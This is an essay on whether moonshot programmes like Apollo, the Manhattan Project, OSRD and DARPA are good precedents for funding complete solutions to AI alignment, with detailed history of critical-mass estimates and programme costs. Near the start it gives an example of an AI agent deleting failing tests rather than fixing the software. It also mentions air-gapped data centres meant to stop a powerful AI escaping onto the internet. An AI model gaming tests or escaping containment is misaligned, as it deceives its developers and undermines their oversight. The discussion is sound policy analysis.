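# Moonshot research programmes as precedents for funding complete solutions to AI alignment

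## What it means to fund research backward from a full objective

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems, including systems more capable than people, reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Governments, charities and AI companies fund research on it, and much of that research makes progress on one part of the problem at a time. Some funders and researchers want more of the money to go to work that aims at the whole solution. Their usual precedent is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and they take the word "moonshot" from the Apollo programme, which landed people on the Moon. Both suggest that a rich sponsor with a fixed goal can get a very hard technical problem solved. The wider history of such programmes is less clear support for this, since many that had a fixed goal and a rich sponsor failed.

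### The basic terms

Open Philanthropy, the charitable funder now called Coefficient Giving, described alignment as creating AI systems that robustly try to do what their designers intended, even once the systems are much more capable than those designers. Suppose a programmer asks an AI agent to make a piece of software pass its tests, meaning that it should repair the software. If the agent deletes the failing tests instead, the programmer can catch it by looking. The definition is harder to meet for superintelligence, AI that is much more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work, because people may be unable to check what it produces.

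Complete-solution research explicitly aims to solve the whole alignment problem. A technique that only stops agents from deleting tests would not count, however useful it was. Resolution, a new nonprofit alignment research organisation, says that ideally, researchers would develop a way of building superintelligence and a theoretical proof that it was safe before building it. It adds that in practice they will probably have to settle for much less.

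To fund research backward from a full objective, a sponsor first defines the end state, then lists what it requires and pays for whatever is missing. Apollo is a clear example. Dreier (2026), in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, recounts that scientists knew very little about the lunar surface at first, and some worried that astronauts would sink into it. A landing needed ground that could support a spacecraft, so NASA paid for robotic probes to photograph the Moon, map it and practise landing on it. These 21 missions took place over seven years and cost about $12 billion, adjusted for inflation.

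Researchers can aim at a complete solution without being funded backward from one, and the reverse is also possible. A theorist on an unrestricted grant may be seeking the whole answer, while an engineer on a lunar probe funded as a step toward a crewed landing need not care about astronauts.

In undirected research, the funder sets no practical objective, and scientists choose questions for what the answers may reveal. Niels Bohr's work on the structure of the atom is a standard example, since he had no immediate use in mind.

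### Undirected research and missions

The best-known argument for undirected research is Vannevar Bush's *Science, the Endless Frontier* (1945), a plan for peacetime science that he sent to the president that July. Bush had spent the war directing scientists as head of the US Office of Scientific Research and Development, which oversaw work including the Manhattan Project. He argued that basic research produces general knowledge, which applied research later uses to answer specific practical questions. Nobody can predict what a particular investigation will find, but Bush thought it statistically certain that some fraction of many investigations would yield something highly useful. He noted that many important discoveries had come from experiments with quite different purposes, and he expected progress against cancer and heart disease to come from discoveries in unrelated subjects, perhaps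 to the surprise of the discoverer.

If that is right, a sponsor who pays only for work aimed at the goal will miss much of the work that would have reached it. Bush therefore wanted the government to support universities and research institutes and let scientists choose their subjects. He estimated that the programme, together with some applied research in the public interest, would cost about $10 million a year at first and perhaps $50 million after five years.

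Bush supported directing research in some cases. He wrote that penicillin reached the troops in time because the government coordinated the work, and that the drug went from the laboratory to mass production in a fraction of the time it would otherwise have taken. But he thought coordination had helped mainly in the development phase. New treatments usually came out of basic studies, and the medical advances of the war had drawn on a large backlog of pre-war science. He urged caution in carrying wartime methods into peacetime.

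Bush's statistics are grounds for expecting something useful from the whole portfolio, but the case for missions starts with sponsors who need one particular result by a particular date. Without a goal, talent and money may also achieve less than they could. In a 1961 speech reprinted in NASA's *The Decision to Go to the Moon*, President John F. Kennedy told Congress that the country had the resources and talents it needed but had "never specified long-range goals on an urgent time schedule". Mission-oriented programmes, meaning publicly or philanthropically funded research organised around a stated practical objective, try to supply such a goal.

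In *Completing the Bush Model*, the political scientist Donald Stokes argued that the bargain behind Bush's plan was bound to fail. A society that expected pure science to supply technology for all its needs would eventually notice the needs still unmet and withdraw its support. Stokes objected more to the idea, common among Bush's readers, that research lies on a single line from basic to applied, so that every step towards use is a step away from understanding. Louis Pasteur does not fit on that line, because he wanted both to understand disease at the most fundamental level and to do something about sick silkworms, anthrax in sheep and spoiled wine. Stokes replaced the line with two separate questions, one about understanding and one about use, whose yes-or-no answers give four categories.

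| | Use does not inspire the work | Use inspires the work |
|---|---|---|
| **Seeks fundamental understanding** | Pure basic research (Bohr) | Use-inspired basic research (Pasteur) |
| **Does not seek it** | No name, though Stokes notes that the box is not empty | Pure applied research (Thomas Edison) |

Research in Edison's box can miss important discoveries, as Stokes illustrates with a story about Edison himself. One night Edison heated a filament in a vacuum, observed an odd effect, wrote it in his notebook and went back to work on electric lighting. Had he asked what the effect meant, he might have shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the electron. Irving Langmuir, by contrast, became fascinated by the surfaces of electronic components that General Electric manufactured, and his work on them earned him a Nobel Prize and gave the company the basis for valuable patents.

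This weakens the objection that a practical goal must drive out deep science in complete-solution research. Resolution aims for a better scientific understanding of how neural networks learn, so that people have principled grounds for trusting AI in situations they cannot easily control. That work would belong in Pasteur's box. But the grid does not show that a sponsor can order such work and expect it by a set date, and we remember Pasteur and Langmuir because their work succeeded.

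### Apollo

Apollo, the programme that gave moonshots their name, had an unusually clear objective. On 25 May 1961 Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely to Earth before the decade was out. NASA first estimated the cost at about $20 billion through the end of the decade, according to American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*, and the number of contractor employees grew from 36,500 in 1960 to 376,700 in 1965. Neil Armstrong stepped onto the Moon on 20 July 1969, and five more landings followed. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* gives the total from 1960 to 1973 as $25.8 billion, or about $309 billion in 2025 dollars, including ground facilities, salaries and overhead. People now use "moonshot" for any mission-oriented programme with one ambitious objective, large resources and, usually, a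 deadline.

### Calls for a Manhattan Project for alignment

Several people have asked for something on this scale for AI safety or alignment, mostly under the Manhattan Project's name. Samuel Hammond made one of the more detailed requests in May 2023. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), in which he expands on an essay he wrote for Politico, gives the project five functions:

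- bring together the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to disclose their plans in confidence and develop shared safety protocols;
- speed up the construction of secure government data centres, with no connection to outside networks, so that a powerful AI could not escape onto the internet;
- compel the companies to collaborate on alignment research, and to train and test risky models in secure facilities;
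- let academics and other outside scientists study the insides of large models;
- give the government its own computing platform for training advanced models.

Hammond thought several billion dollars would pay for training runs that pushed the technology to its limits. For comparison, he estimated that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, cost no more than $200 million to train, and that the original Manhattan Project cost $24 billion in today's money.

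Hammond mainly wanted the project to produce knowledge. The government would train models far beyond what companies could justify commercially, including some that might be dangerous, and learn how they behave years before companies built similar ones. He did not think anyone could perfect a superintelligence in the laboratory, and he allowed that the project might produce solid evidence for shutting the whole enterprise down. So the proposal borrows the Manhattan Project's urgency and secure sites, but it has no finished solution to plan backward from.

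Judd Rosenblatt came closer to asking for complete-solution research. His op-ed *How Trump can make AI safe*, published in the Las Vegas Review-Journal around the start of Donald Trump's second term, calls for much more money for "neglected, moonshot approaches to AI alignment", with several unconventional lines of research running at once. Rosenblatt writes of "solving alignment" but doesn't give a budget, a deadline or a way to tell whether the problem has been solved. He also has a stake in such funding, because he runs AE Studio, a company that does alignment research and has described its own strategy as a "neglected approach".

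A third proposal, Corlouer's *Funding the AI alignment institute, a Manhattan project scale for AI alignment*, is mainly about size. It calls for hundreds to thousands of full-time researchers and engineers, with enough computing resources to compete with the top AI companies. The institute would pay competitive wages, partly to draw leading researchers away from risky work on making AI more capable.

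A "Manhattan Project for AI" can also mean a project to build dangerous AI faster. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) notes that in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged such a programme to race to artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work. Rosenblatt agreed with the commission about the urgency and wanted alignment added to the programme. Others distrust the analogy altogether. *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a 'Manhattan Project'* (Nolan, 2025) reports a warning from Schmidt, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety that treating the AI race like the Manhattan Project could backfire.

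By 2026 ambitious alignment work had substantial philanthropic funding, though far less than Apollo had received. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* argues for such funding now because superintelligence might arrive in the next few years and AI systems can now help with the theory.

### What counts as success, and why famous successes mislead

To be a helpful precedent for these proposals, a programme should have reached the objective its sponsor stated at the outset, at roughly the planned time and cost. The objective has to be the original one because a sponsor can nearly always find something to praise afterwards. Other useful results are byproducts, which may well justify the money but don't show that the programme worked.

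Apollo counts as a success. It met its deadline with five months to spare and cost less than a third more than NASA's first estimate. The Manhattan Project is harder to judge. *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine 2009) gives the original estimate as about $148 million for 1942 to 1944 and the eventual cost as $2.2 billion through 1946, around fifteen times as much. But the project produced the bomb, so it would be unreasonable to call it a failure. Meeting the objective has to count for more than staying within budget, and it helps to report the two separately.

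The bigger problem is that people cite the Manhattan Project and Apollo because they worked, so their success is weak evidence of how often such programmes work. Mills and Mills, in *The Auspicious History—and Future—of Basic Science Research*, observe that every crisis leads politicians and pundits to call for a Manhattan Project, and that the idea of government marshalling science to solve big problems is a legacy of that project and Apollo. Hammond concedes that "a Manhattan Project for X" is a cliché that seldom merits the hype, but makes an exception for AI.

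Suppose, as an invented example, that sponsors launch 100 moonshots and 10 reach their objective, and that people remember 8 of the 10 successes but only 9 of the 90 failures. Anyone who surveys the 17 remembered programmes will find that 8, or 47%, succeeded, when the true rate was 10%. In general, the odds of success among remembered programmes equal the true odds multiplied by how many times likelier people are to remember a success than a failure, which is eight here.

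Real programmes do drop out of view in this way. After the oil crises of the 1970s, the US government funded a long effort in energy technology. Stine puts its cost from 1974 to 2008 at $118 billion, compared with $98 billion for Apollo and $22 billion for the Manhattan Project, all in 2008 dollars. Annual spending was lower because the effort lasted 35 years, but observers have generally judged the energy programmes of the 1970s less successful than the other two. One of the best-known parts of the effort was the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which Congress created in 1980 to support large projects that industry thought too uncertain. It ended in 1986 amid falling energy prices, environmental problems, administrative trouble and a lack of support from the Reagan administration, and nobody proposes it as a model for AI safety.

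Apollo is unusual even among NASA's programmes. Most of the later ones missed their original schedules, according to The Planetary Society. Dreier points out that Apollo remains the only programme to have landed people on the Moon. As of March 2026, its successor, Artemis, was not due to make its first landing until 2028.

A list made up only of successes also cannot show what caused them. Apollo had a clear goal and a great deal of money, but if failed programmes had both too, then those were not enough. Checking this requires looking at programmes that missed their objectives, and neither Hammond's post nor Rosenblatt's op-ed mentions the US War on Cancer, fusion energy or Japan's Fifth Generation computer project. Adding such cases would make it possible to ask what the successful programmes had that the others lacked, although it would not give a trustworthy success rate, because the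 cases are few and fairly famous themselves.

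## The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project was the wartime programme in which the United States, with British and Canadian help, built the first atomic bombs. The US Army organised it in August 1942 and soon put General Leslie Groves in command. By then physicists had spent more than three years finding out whether a bomb was possible. The answer depended heavily on how much uranium a bomb would need.

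### The critical mass

In late 1938 the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann fired neutrons at uranium and found much lighter elements in the products. Over Christmas, Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split in two, a process Frisch named fission. Fission releases a great deal of energy and two or three neutrons, which can split further nuclei in a chain reaction. Niels Bohr concluded that most of the fission occurred in uranium-235, a rare isotope (a variety of an element with a slightly different mass) that makes up 0.7% of natural uranium. *The Science Before the War* (Mills and Mills, 2020) recounts that he warned colleagues that someone could make a bomb from it, but only with the efforts of an entire nation.

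A chain reaction needs a minimum mass because neutrons escape. Fission releases them throughout a lump of uranium, but they leave only through its surface. Doubling a sphere's radius gives it eight times as much uranium but only four times as much surface, so a smaller share of the neutrons escapes. In a small sphere, so many escape that each fission causes, on average, fewer than one further fission, and the reaction stops. At the critical mass, the production and escape of neutrons balance. Above it, the fissions multiply and the sphere can explode.

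Frisch was a refugee in Birmingham by early 1940, when he asked his colleague Rudolf Peierls what would happen in a large lump of pure uranium-235. Peierls had already published a formula for the critical mass but had not put numbers into it, according to Reed (2025), in *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*. In the memorandum that they wrote for the British government, *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, the two men supplied the numbers:

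1. Each fission releases 2.3 neutrons on average.
2. The cross-section of a nucleus, meaning the target area it presents to a neutron, is 10 barns, where a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres. Almost every collision causes fission.
3. At a density of 15 grams per cubic centimetre, the metal holds about 3.8 × 10²² nuclei per cubic centimetre. A neutron therefore travels 1 ÷ (3.8 × 10²² × 10⁻²³), or about 2.6 cm, before it splits a nucleus.
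4. With 2.3 neutrons per fission and no scattering, the critical radius is 0.8 times that distance, or 2.1 cm.
5. A sphere of that radius has a volume of about 39 cubic centimetres and weighs about 600 grams.

The true figure is 46 kg, more than seventy times as much. The main mistake was in the second step. The best modern value for the fission cross-section is about 1.2 barns. Mark Chadwick thinks a measurement from Paris misled them (*Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data*, 2021). It gave 10 to 11 barns, but it counted every kind of collision in natural uranium, including those that only deflect the neutron. *Frisch's likely path to the 2.1 cm critical radius* (2026) puts their value at twenty times the fission cross-section known in 1940 and says they also ignored scattering, which physicists knew to be large.

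Those two errors pulled in opposite directions. With a cross-section of 1.24 barns and a more accurate density of 18.9, a neutron travels about 17 cm before causing fission, and the 0.8 rule then gives a mass of nearly 190 kg. Scattering brings the figure down, because a neutron that keeps changing direction takes longer to get out and has more chances to split something on the way. The formula used from 1943 at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, allows for this:

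r = 1.81 × √(F × T ÷ (ν − 1)) ÷ (1 + 0.9 × (ν − 1) × T ÷ F)

Here r is the critical radius, F is the average distance a neutron travels before causing fission (17 cm), T is roughly the distance it travels before a collision that changes its course (4 cm), and ν is the number of neutrons per fission (2.57 by modern measurement). These values give a radius of just under 9 cm and a mass of about 55 kg. The modern figure of 46 kg comes from a detailed computer simulation.

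### A clear goal and a wrong number

*Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) judges the memorandum's analysis fundamentally sound despite the arithmetic. The British government set up a committee, code-named MAUD, to look into it. James Chadwick, a committee member who had discovered the neutron, saw that the memorandum's cross-section was far too big and had it measured again at Liverpool.

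In summer 1941, the MAUD Committee (1941) reported that it had begun with "more skepticism than belief" but now thought a bomb was practicable. It estimated that about 25 pounds (11 kg) of uranium-235 would explode with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT, that a plant making three bombs a month would cost about £5 million, and that the material for the first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. The committee admitted that nobody could test the main principle on a small scale, because anything below the critical mass would do nothing. It still thought its estimate of the critical size was unlikely to be wrong enough to change the conclusion.

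The estimates kept changing after that. Mark Chadwick collected the ones below. They include two from Los Alamos, one by its director, Robert Oppenheimer, and one by Hans Bethe, who led its theorists.

| Estimate | Fission cross-section assumed (barns) | Critical mass of uranium-235 (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Frisch and Peierls, March 1940 | 10 | 0.6 |
| MAUD Committee, 1941, "most likely" | 2 | 9 |
| MAUD Committee, 1941, "pessimistic" | 1.5 | 43 |
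| Oppenheimer, April 1943 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Bethe, 1943 | 1.6 | 83 |
| Modern value | 1.24 | 46 |

Luck made some of these figures more accurate. The physicists tended to assume too large a cross-section and too few neutrons per fission, and the errors partly cancelled.

The goal stayed the same throughout. Whether the critical mass was 1 kg or 100 kg, the project had to obtain more than that amount of fissile material (material that can sustain a fast chain reaction) and bring it together quickly. The physicists also knew from theory which quantities to measure, and they knew what each new measurement meant for the bomb. This gave them a progress signal (a measurement that shows whether work is getting closer to the real objective).

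The uncertainty mainly hurt the people planning the factories. In October 1942 Groves asked scientists in Chicago how accurate their estimate of the material needed per bomb was. He expected to hear 25 or 50 percent, but they told him it was right to within a factor of ten. In his memoirs he compared himself to a caterer who must be ready for anywhere between ten and a thousand guests. A clear goal can also be out of reach. If the critical mass had been several tonnes, the goal would have been just as clear, but nobody could have made enough uranium-235 during the war.

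### Several routes at once

A draft of the British report reached Vannevar Bush at the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) in July 1941. Bush had been doubtful about a bomb until then. In October he took the case to President Roosevelt, who gave him permission to proceed. The Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor brought the United States into the war in December.

The two candidate materials for the bomb were uranium-235 and plutonium. Uranium-235 was fairly well understood, but it is chemically identical to the uranium-238 that makes up nearly all natural uranium, so engineers would have to separate the two using a mass difference of about 1%. Plutonium forms when uranium-238 absorbs a neutron. It is much easier to separate from uranium because it is a different element and chemical methods work, but researchers at Berkeley had first made it only in December 1940, and hardly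 anything was known about it.

By the spring of 1942 OSRD was backing five ways to produce fissile material: three methods of separating uranium-235 (centrifuges, gaseous diffusion and electromagnets) and two kinds of reactor for making plutonium. James Conant, Bush's deputy, argued against choosing between them. He thought all five looked equally promising, but one might prove six months or a year slower than another, so dropping some at that stage might mean unknowingly "betting on the slower horse".

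Lenfle (2011), in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*, uses the project to study when this kind of hedging makes sense. A parallel strategy means pursuing two or more different approaches to the same task when success with any one of them would be enough. If each approach had an independent 40% chance of working, for example, two would give a 64% chance that at least one works, three would give 78%, four 87% and five 92%. Economists at the RAND Corporation who studied military research in the 1950s concluded that there was little to gain beyond three or four approaches. One of them, Richard Nelson, thought the strategy suited cases where nobody knew enough to pick a winner and there was no time to try one approach after another. When there was more time, he favoured doing more background research before starting development.

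The project's leaders feared that Germany would build a bomb first, so to save time they ran several approaches side by side and overlapped the stages of each. In November 1942 they decided to skip the pilot stage and go straight from research to full-scale production. On 2 December, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction, in a pile of uranium and graphite. This proved that reactors could work, but the pile would have needed 70,000 years to make enough plutonium for one bomb. At Hanford in Washington State, DuPont designed and built the plutonium works while scientists were still doing the research that the design depended on. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, other contractors built an electromagnetic plant and a gaseous diffusion plant for uranium. The project dropped centrifuges and, soon afterwards, heavy-water reactors.

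By the spring of 1944 neither uranium method was enriching the metal enough, and deliveries were behind schedule. That June Oppenheimer suggested combining methods, an option the project had overlooked while treating them as competitors. The Navy had been working on thermal diffusion, in which the lighter isotope drifts towards a hot surface. Frisch and Peierls had recommended this method in 1940, and the project had discarded it as unpromising. It could not produce bomb-grade uranium alone, but it could enrich the metal slightly before the other plants enriched it further. Groves gave a contractor 90 days to build a thermal diffusion plant. By the spring of 1945 uranium was passing from thermal diffusion to gaseous diffusion and then to the electromagnetic plant. Lenfle thinks earlier writers on parallel strategies missed the possibility of combining methods because they assumed a manager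 picks one winner from competing methods.

### The plutonium crisis of 1944

Los Alamos also worked on more than one bomb design. Most of its early effort went into a gun, in which ordinary explosive fires one piece of fissile material into another so that the two exceed the critical mass only together. The laboratory concentrated on a 17-foot plutonium gun called Thin Man because it assumed that a uranium version would then need only minor changes. A small group under Seth Neddermeyer worked on implosion as a backup, and a smaller one studied a hydrogen bomb, which nobody expected to finish during the war.

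A gun-type bomb has to join its pieces quickly, because they pass the critical point before they are fully joined, and a stray neutron at that moment can start the chain reaction early. The energy then blows the pieces apart and the bomb fizzles. Some stray neutrons come from spontaneous fission, when a nucleus splits without anything hitting it, so physicists needed to know how often this happened in plutonium. Until 1944 they could measure the rate only on tiny samples made with the Berkeley cyclotron, a particle accelerator.

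The first sample of reactor-made plutonium came from the prototype at Oak Ridge and reached Los Alamos in April 1944. Emilio Segrè's group found that its rate of spontaneous fission was five times that of the cyclotron material. In a reactor, some plutonium-239 absorbs another neutron and becomes plutonium-240, which splits spontaneously far more often. The group kept measuring until July, and the result held. Reactors were the only practical source of plutonium, so Los Alamos had to abandon Thin Man. A gun fast enough to use this plutonium would have been impossibly large, and separating plutonium-240 from plutonium-239 would have been harder than separating the uranium isotopes, because their masses are even closer.

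The project now had no bomb that could use the plutonium coming from Hanford. The gun would still work with uranium-235, but Oak Ridge could not yet supply it. On 20 July Oppenheimer told his administrative board to give implosion "all possible priority" while still doing everything essential on the uranium gun. He reorganised the laboratory within weeks, as *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (Carr, 2021) describes. On 14 August the laboratory formally established two divisions, one for the physics of the implosion bomb under Robert Bacher and one for its explosives under the chemist George Kistiakowsky. Kistiakowsky took over the implosion work from Neddermeyer, who became an adviser.

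In an implosion bomb, high explosive surrounds a ball of plutonium and crushes it. The critical mass falls with the square of the density, so at twice the normal density, a quarter as much plutonium is enough. A ball that is safe at normal density can therefore become critical without added material. The squeeze takes microseconds, which leaves stray neutrons much less time to start the chain reaction too early.

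Explosions spread outwards, but Los Alamos needed many of them to merge into a single, perfectly symmetrical wave moving inwards. For centuries people had used explosives mainly as a crude destructive force, Brown and Borovina (2021) write in *The Trinity High Explosive Implosion System*. Los Alamos solved the problem with explosive lenses, charges shaped to bend a detonation wave roughly as a glass lens bends light, and electrical detonators that fired together. This took hundreds of experiments. Meanwhile, according to *The Taming of Plutonium* (2021), the chemists and metallurgists who had been struggling to purify plutonium had to learn how to make it hold a precise and stable shape. Hanford's first reactor did not start until September 1944, and Morgan (2021), in *The Origins of Blast Loaded Vessels*, dates the first delivery of its plutonium to Los Alamos to February 1945. The laboratory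 froze the bomb's design at about the same time.

Few people at Los Alamos would have trusted this device in combat without a full test. A failure over enemy territory would have lost the surprise and might have let the enemy recover the plutonium. Just before the test, Kistiakowsky spent most of a night using a dental drill to open air pockets in faulty blocks of explosive so that he could fill them. A trial implosion without plutonium gave discouraging results. On 16 July 1945, in the Trinity test, the bomb exploded in the New Mexico desert with a force of about 20,000 tons of TNT. On 6 August, the United States dropped a uranium gun bomb on Hiroshima without having tested one at full scale. Three days later, it dropped a plutonium implosion bomb on Nagasaki.

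The project would still have produced a working bomb without plutonium, because the uranium gun worked. But Oak Ridge made uranium-235 so slowly that Norman Ramsey, a physicist at Los Alamos, expected uranium bombs alone to have little military effect for some time. The backup design, which used plutonium, let the project make bombs in quantity.

### Where the money went

The project employed about 125,000 people at its peak in 1944, most of them building or running the plants. Los Alamos never had more than a few thousand. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts total spending to the end of 1945 at about $1.9 billion.

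| | Cost ($ million) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge (uranium-235) | 1,188 | 63% |
| Hanford (plutonium) | 390 | 21% |
| Special operating materials | 103 | 5% |
| Los Alamos | 74 | 4% |
| Research and development | 70 | 4% |

The two production sites took 84% of the money, while Los Alamos and the separate research budget together took 8%. The gaseous diffusion plant alone cost nearly seven times as much as Los Alamos. The division between science and production is not exact, since Oak Ridge's total includes $27 million for its research laboratory and Los Alamos built weapons as well as studying them. Still, most of the budget paid for factories, so its size is a poor guide to how much to spend on a problem that needs none.

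### How the United States organised wartime research

Before the Army took it over, fission research was one of dozens of programmes at the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD). *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) argues that people invoke the Manhattan Project too readily and should look at OSRD, the agency behind it. OSRD spent $536 million on more than 2,500 contracts, covering problems from radar to malaria. It had spent only $19 million on fission when it handed that work to the Army in May 1943, compared with $28 million on radar.

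OSRD generally contracted research out to universities and companies, which it chose for speed and quality rather than price. Its contracts set an objective but left the method to the researchers. They were usually short and could be renewed if the work went well. Military officers helped choose the problems, and OSRD stayed involved with its inventions through manufacture and sometimes through their use in battle. Bush's first condition for any project was that it would help win the war. The agency therefore mostly relied on existing basic science, as Gross and Sampat (2020) explain in *Organizing Crisis Innovation*, though it funded some fundamental work on fission because the potential benefit was so large.

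The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) did not always run rival approaches side by side. Radar advanced mainly through steady improvement of one technology, much of it in a single laboratory at MIT. For penicillin, OSRD supported both growing the drug from mould and synthesising it, but only the first method worked during the war. Supporting both may also have done harm, as companies reportedly hesitated to build plants for growing penicillin because a synthetic version might make the plants worthless. In the malaria programme, researchers tested more than 14,000 compounds, but the troops ended up using atabrine, which had been on sale before the war.

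Gross and Sampat are cautious about applying the model to other problems. The urgency of war made leading scientists drop their own work, and the government, as the customer, could order the results into use. They largely agree with an earlier critique by David Mowery and colleagues, who argued that the Manhattan Project is a poor model for research on climate change. The users of climate research are countless households and companies with different needs and equipment they have already paid for. OSRD's broad portfolio may fit such problems better than a single moonshot would, but private firms would still have to adopt the results, and governments would have to cooperate on a far larger scale. Gross and Sampat also note that much of the evidence comes from OSRD's own leaders, who had their own views on post-war science policy to promote. In other work, they find that OSRD had long-lasting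 effects on where Americans invented and what they invented.

### Was it engineering on finished science?

People who doubt that a sponsor can order a scientific breakthrough often say, with good reason, that the Manhattan Project was mostly engineering and that the science was already done. Mills and Mills trace the bomb back through decades of research that nobody had directed towards weapons, from a botanist's observation in 1827 of pollen grains moving in water to Einstein's 1905 papers and the physics of the 1930s. Physicists could formulate the problem fairly clearly by the summer of 1940, according to *Statement Of The Problem*, a chapter of Henry Smyth's official history. A government programme that started in 1942 with only the physics of 1900 could not have produced a bomb in three years.

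But "finished" is too strong, because the same chapter adds that in 1940 physicists were still far from knowing whether they could ever get a chain reaction. The Chicago reactor settled that only in December 1942. That year chemists had purified just two micrograms of plutonium as an oxide. Smyth remarked that some entries on the Chicago laboratory's research list for 1943 were whole fields that scientists might profitably study for years. Many nuclear measurements were uncertain by more than 25 to 50% at the start of the project, and Mark Chadwick reports that physicists had often reduced this to less than 5 to 10% by 1945.

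Much of this research measured quantities that the theory had already identified, and it was fairly safe to plan around. Plutonium was riskier. Scientists knew that spontaneous fission could make a gun-type bomb fail, but they committed most of Los Alamos to the gun before they could measure the fission rate in reactor-made plutonium. The rate turned out to be too high, and they had to abandon the plutonium gun, their main design. Implosion depended on the physics of shock waves and flowing metal, which most of them knew much less well than nuclear physics. According to Brown and Borovina, how to turn many diverging explosions into one converging explosion was still practically unknown in the spring of 1944, a little over a year before Trinity.

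## DARPA and its programme managers

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds new military technology for the US Department of Defense. President Eisenhower's administration created it as ARPA in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. DARPA runs roughly 250 programmes at a time, each with its own limited objective, and expects many to fail, whereas the Manhattan Project put its whole budget behind one weapon. About 100 programme managers choose what to fund. DARPA has no laboratories, so universities and companies do the work.

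### How a programme runs

Most programme managers come from universities, companies or other parts of government and leave after three to five years. Kathleen Fisher, a computer scientist at Tufts University, was the founding manager of High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), which tried to protect the software in vehicles from hackers. It followed the usual steps:

1. The manager describes a capability that does not exist yet and persuades the agency's leaders to pay for it. In DARPA's *High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS)* (2012), the call for bids, the capability was a way to build vehicle software that works correctly and has the right safety and security properties.
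2. The agency invites bids. Fisher presented the programme to possible bidders on 21 February 2012, DARPA posted the call two days later, and bidders had until 10 July.
3. The manager chooses several teams and gives them contracts for different parts of the problem, or for rival approaches to the same part. In HACMS an Australian group built operating systems, a company called Galois designed programming languages, and Boeing adapted the results to a helicopter.
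4. The teams work towards fixed milestones. HACMS had three phases of 18 months, each ending with an attack by professional hackers.
5. After each milestone the manager can continue a contract, change it or stop paying. If the work succeeds, the manager looks for a military service or company to take it over.

Short terms bring in people with recent technical knowledge, and a manager who is leaving soon has less reason to protect a failing programme. But a long programme can continue after everyone who understood the original plan has left.

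### The Heilmeier catechism

George Heilmeier, who ran DARPA from 1975 to 1977, wrote eight questions for anyone proposing a programme. DARPA still uses them and lists them in its *Heilmeier Catechism*. The table paraphrases the questions and gives answers for HACMS, pieced together from later accounts, mainly by the programme's managers.

| Question | Answer for HACMS |
|---|---|
| What are you trying to do, in plain words? | Build vehicles that hackers cannot take over remotely |
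| How do people do it now, and what are the limits? | They rely on obscurity and a lack of network connections, but vehicles are increasingly connected |
| What is new, and why should it work? | Mathematical proof that the code is correct, which researchers had recently achieved for two complex programs |
| Who cares? | The armed forces, and makers of cars and medical devices |
| What are the risks? | Proofs take a lot of expert labour, and the proven code may run slowly |
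| What will it cost? | $50 million to $80 million |
| How long will it take? | Four and a half years |
| What are the mid-term and final exams? | Professional hackers attack the vehicles after each phase |

The last question requires proposers to name a progress signal before the agency spends any money. This is hard for undirected research, since Niels Bohr could hardly have named a final exam for his work on the atom. A proposer can also answer badly, by choosing an exam that measures something easier than the real objective.

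### ARPANET

DARPA's most famous success, the ARPANET, predates the catechism. In 1966 Robert Taylor, who headed the agency's computing office, had three terminals in his room, each connected to a different distant computer, but the computers were not connected to one another. He obtained about $1 million for a network and recruited Lawrence Roberts from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory to manage it. The network was meant to let researchers whom the agency already funded use one another's computers.

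The network, ARPANET, used packet switching. A computer cuts a message into small addressed blocks, other computers pass each block along whatever route is free, and the receiving computer reassembles them. Paul Baran in the United States and Donald Davies in Britain had already worked out the idea independently, so Roberts did not have to wait for someone to invent it. In 1968 the agency asked for bids to build the small computers that would route the packets, and the engineering firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman won the contract. On 29 October 1969 a student at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to log in to a machine at the Stanford Research Institute. The machine crashed after receiving two letters. By December the network connected four sites.

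ARPANET reached its objective quickly, and in 1975 the agency handed its operation to another part of the Defense Department. But people used it more for email, which had not been in the plan, than for using distant computers. Robert Kahn and Vinton Cerf designed rules for connecting separate networks, which ARPANET adopted in January 1983 and which became the basis of the internet. ARPANET is famous mainly for these later developments.

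### Strategic Computing

By 1983 Kahn was running the computing office and had a much bigger plan, the Strategic Computing Initiative. Its goal was machine intelligence, meaning computers that could see, understand speech, reason and plan. In computing, it was the closest DARPA came to setting a complete objective and then funding the work needed to reach it. DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983) put the cost of the first five years at about $600 million and started from three military applications: a driverless land vehicle, an automated assistant for fighter pilots (the Pilot's Associate), and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle.

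For each application the planners worked out which abilities it needed, then what computers those abilities would need, then what chips. They imagined, for example, a reconnaissance vehicle that could find its own way across 50 km of country, at speeds of up to 60 km/h. It would need a vision system and an expert system, a program that applies if-then rules gathered from human experts. By scaling up from laboratory experiments, they arrived at these figures:

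| | Needed for the vehicle | Available in 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in the expert system | 6,500 | about 2,000 |
| Rules applied per second | 7,000 | 50 to 100 |
| Computer instructions per second for vision | 10 to 100 billion | 30 to 40 million |

All this had to fit in a space of at most 15 cubic feet and run on less than a kilowatt.

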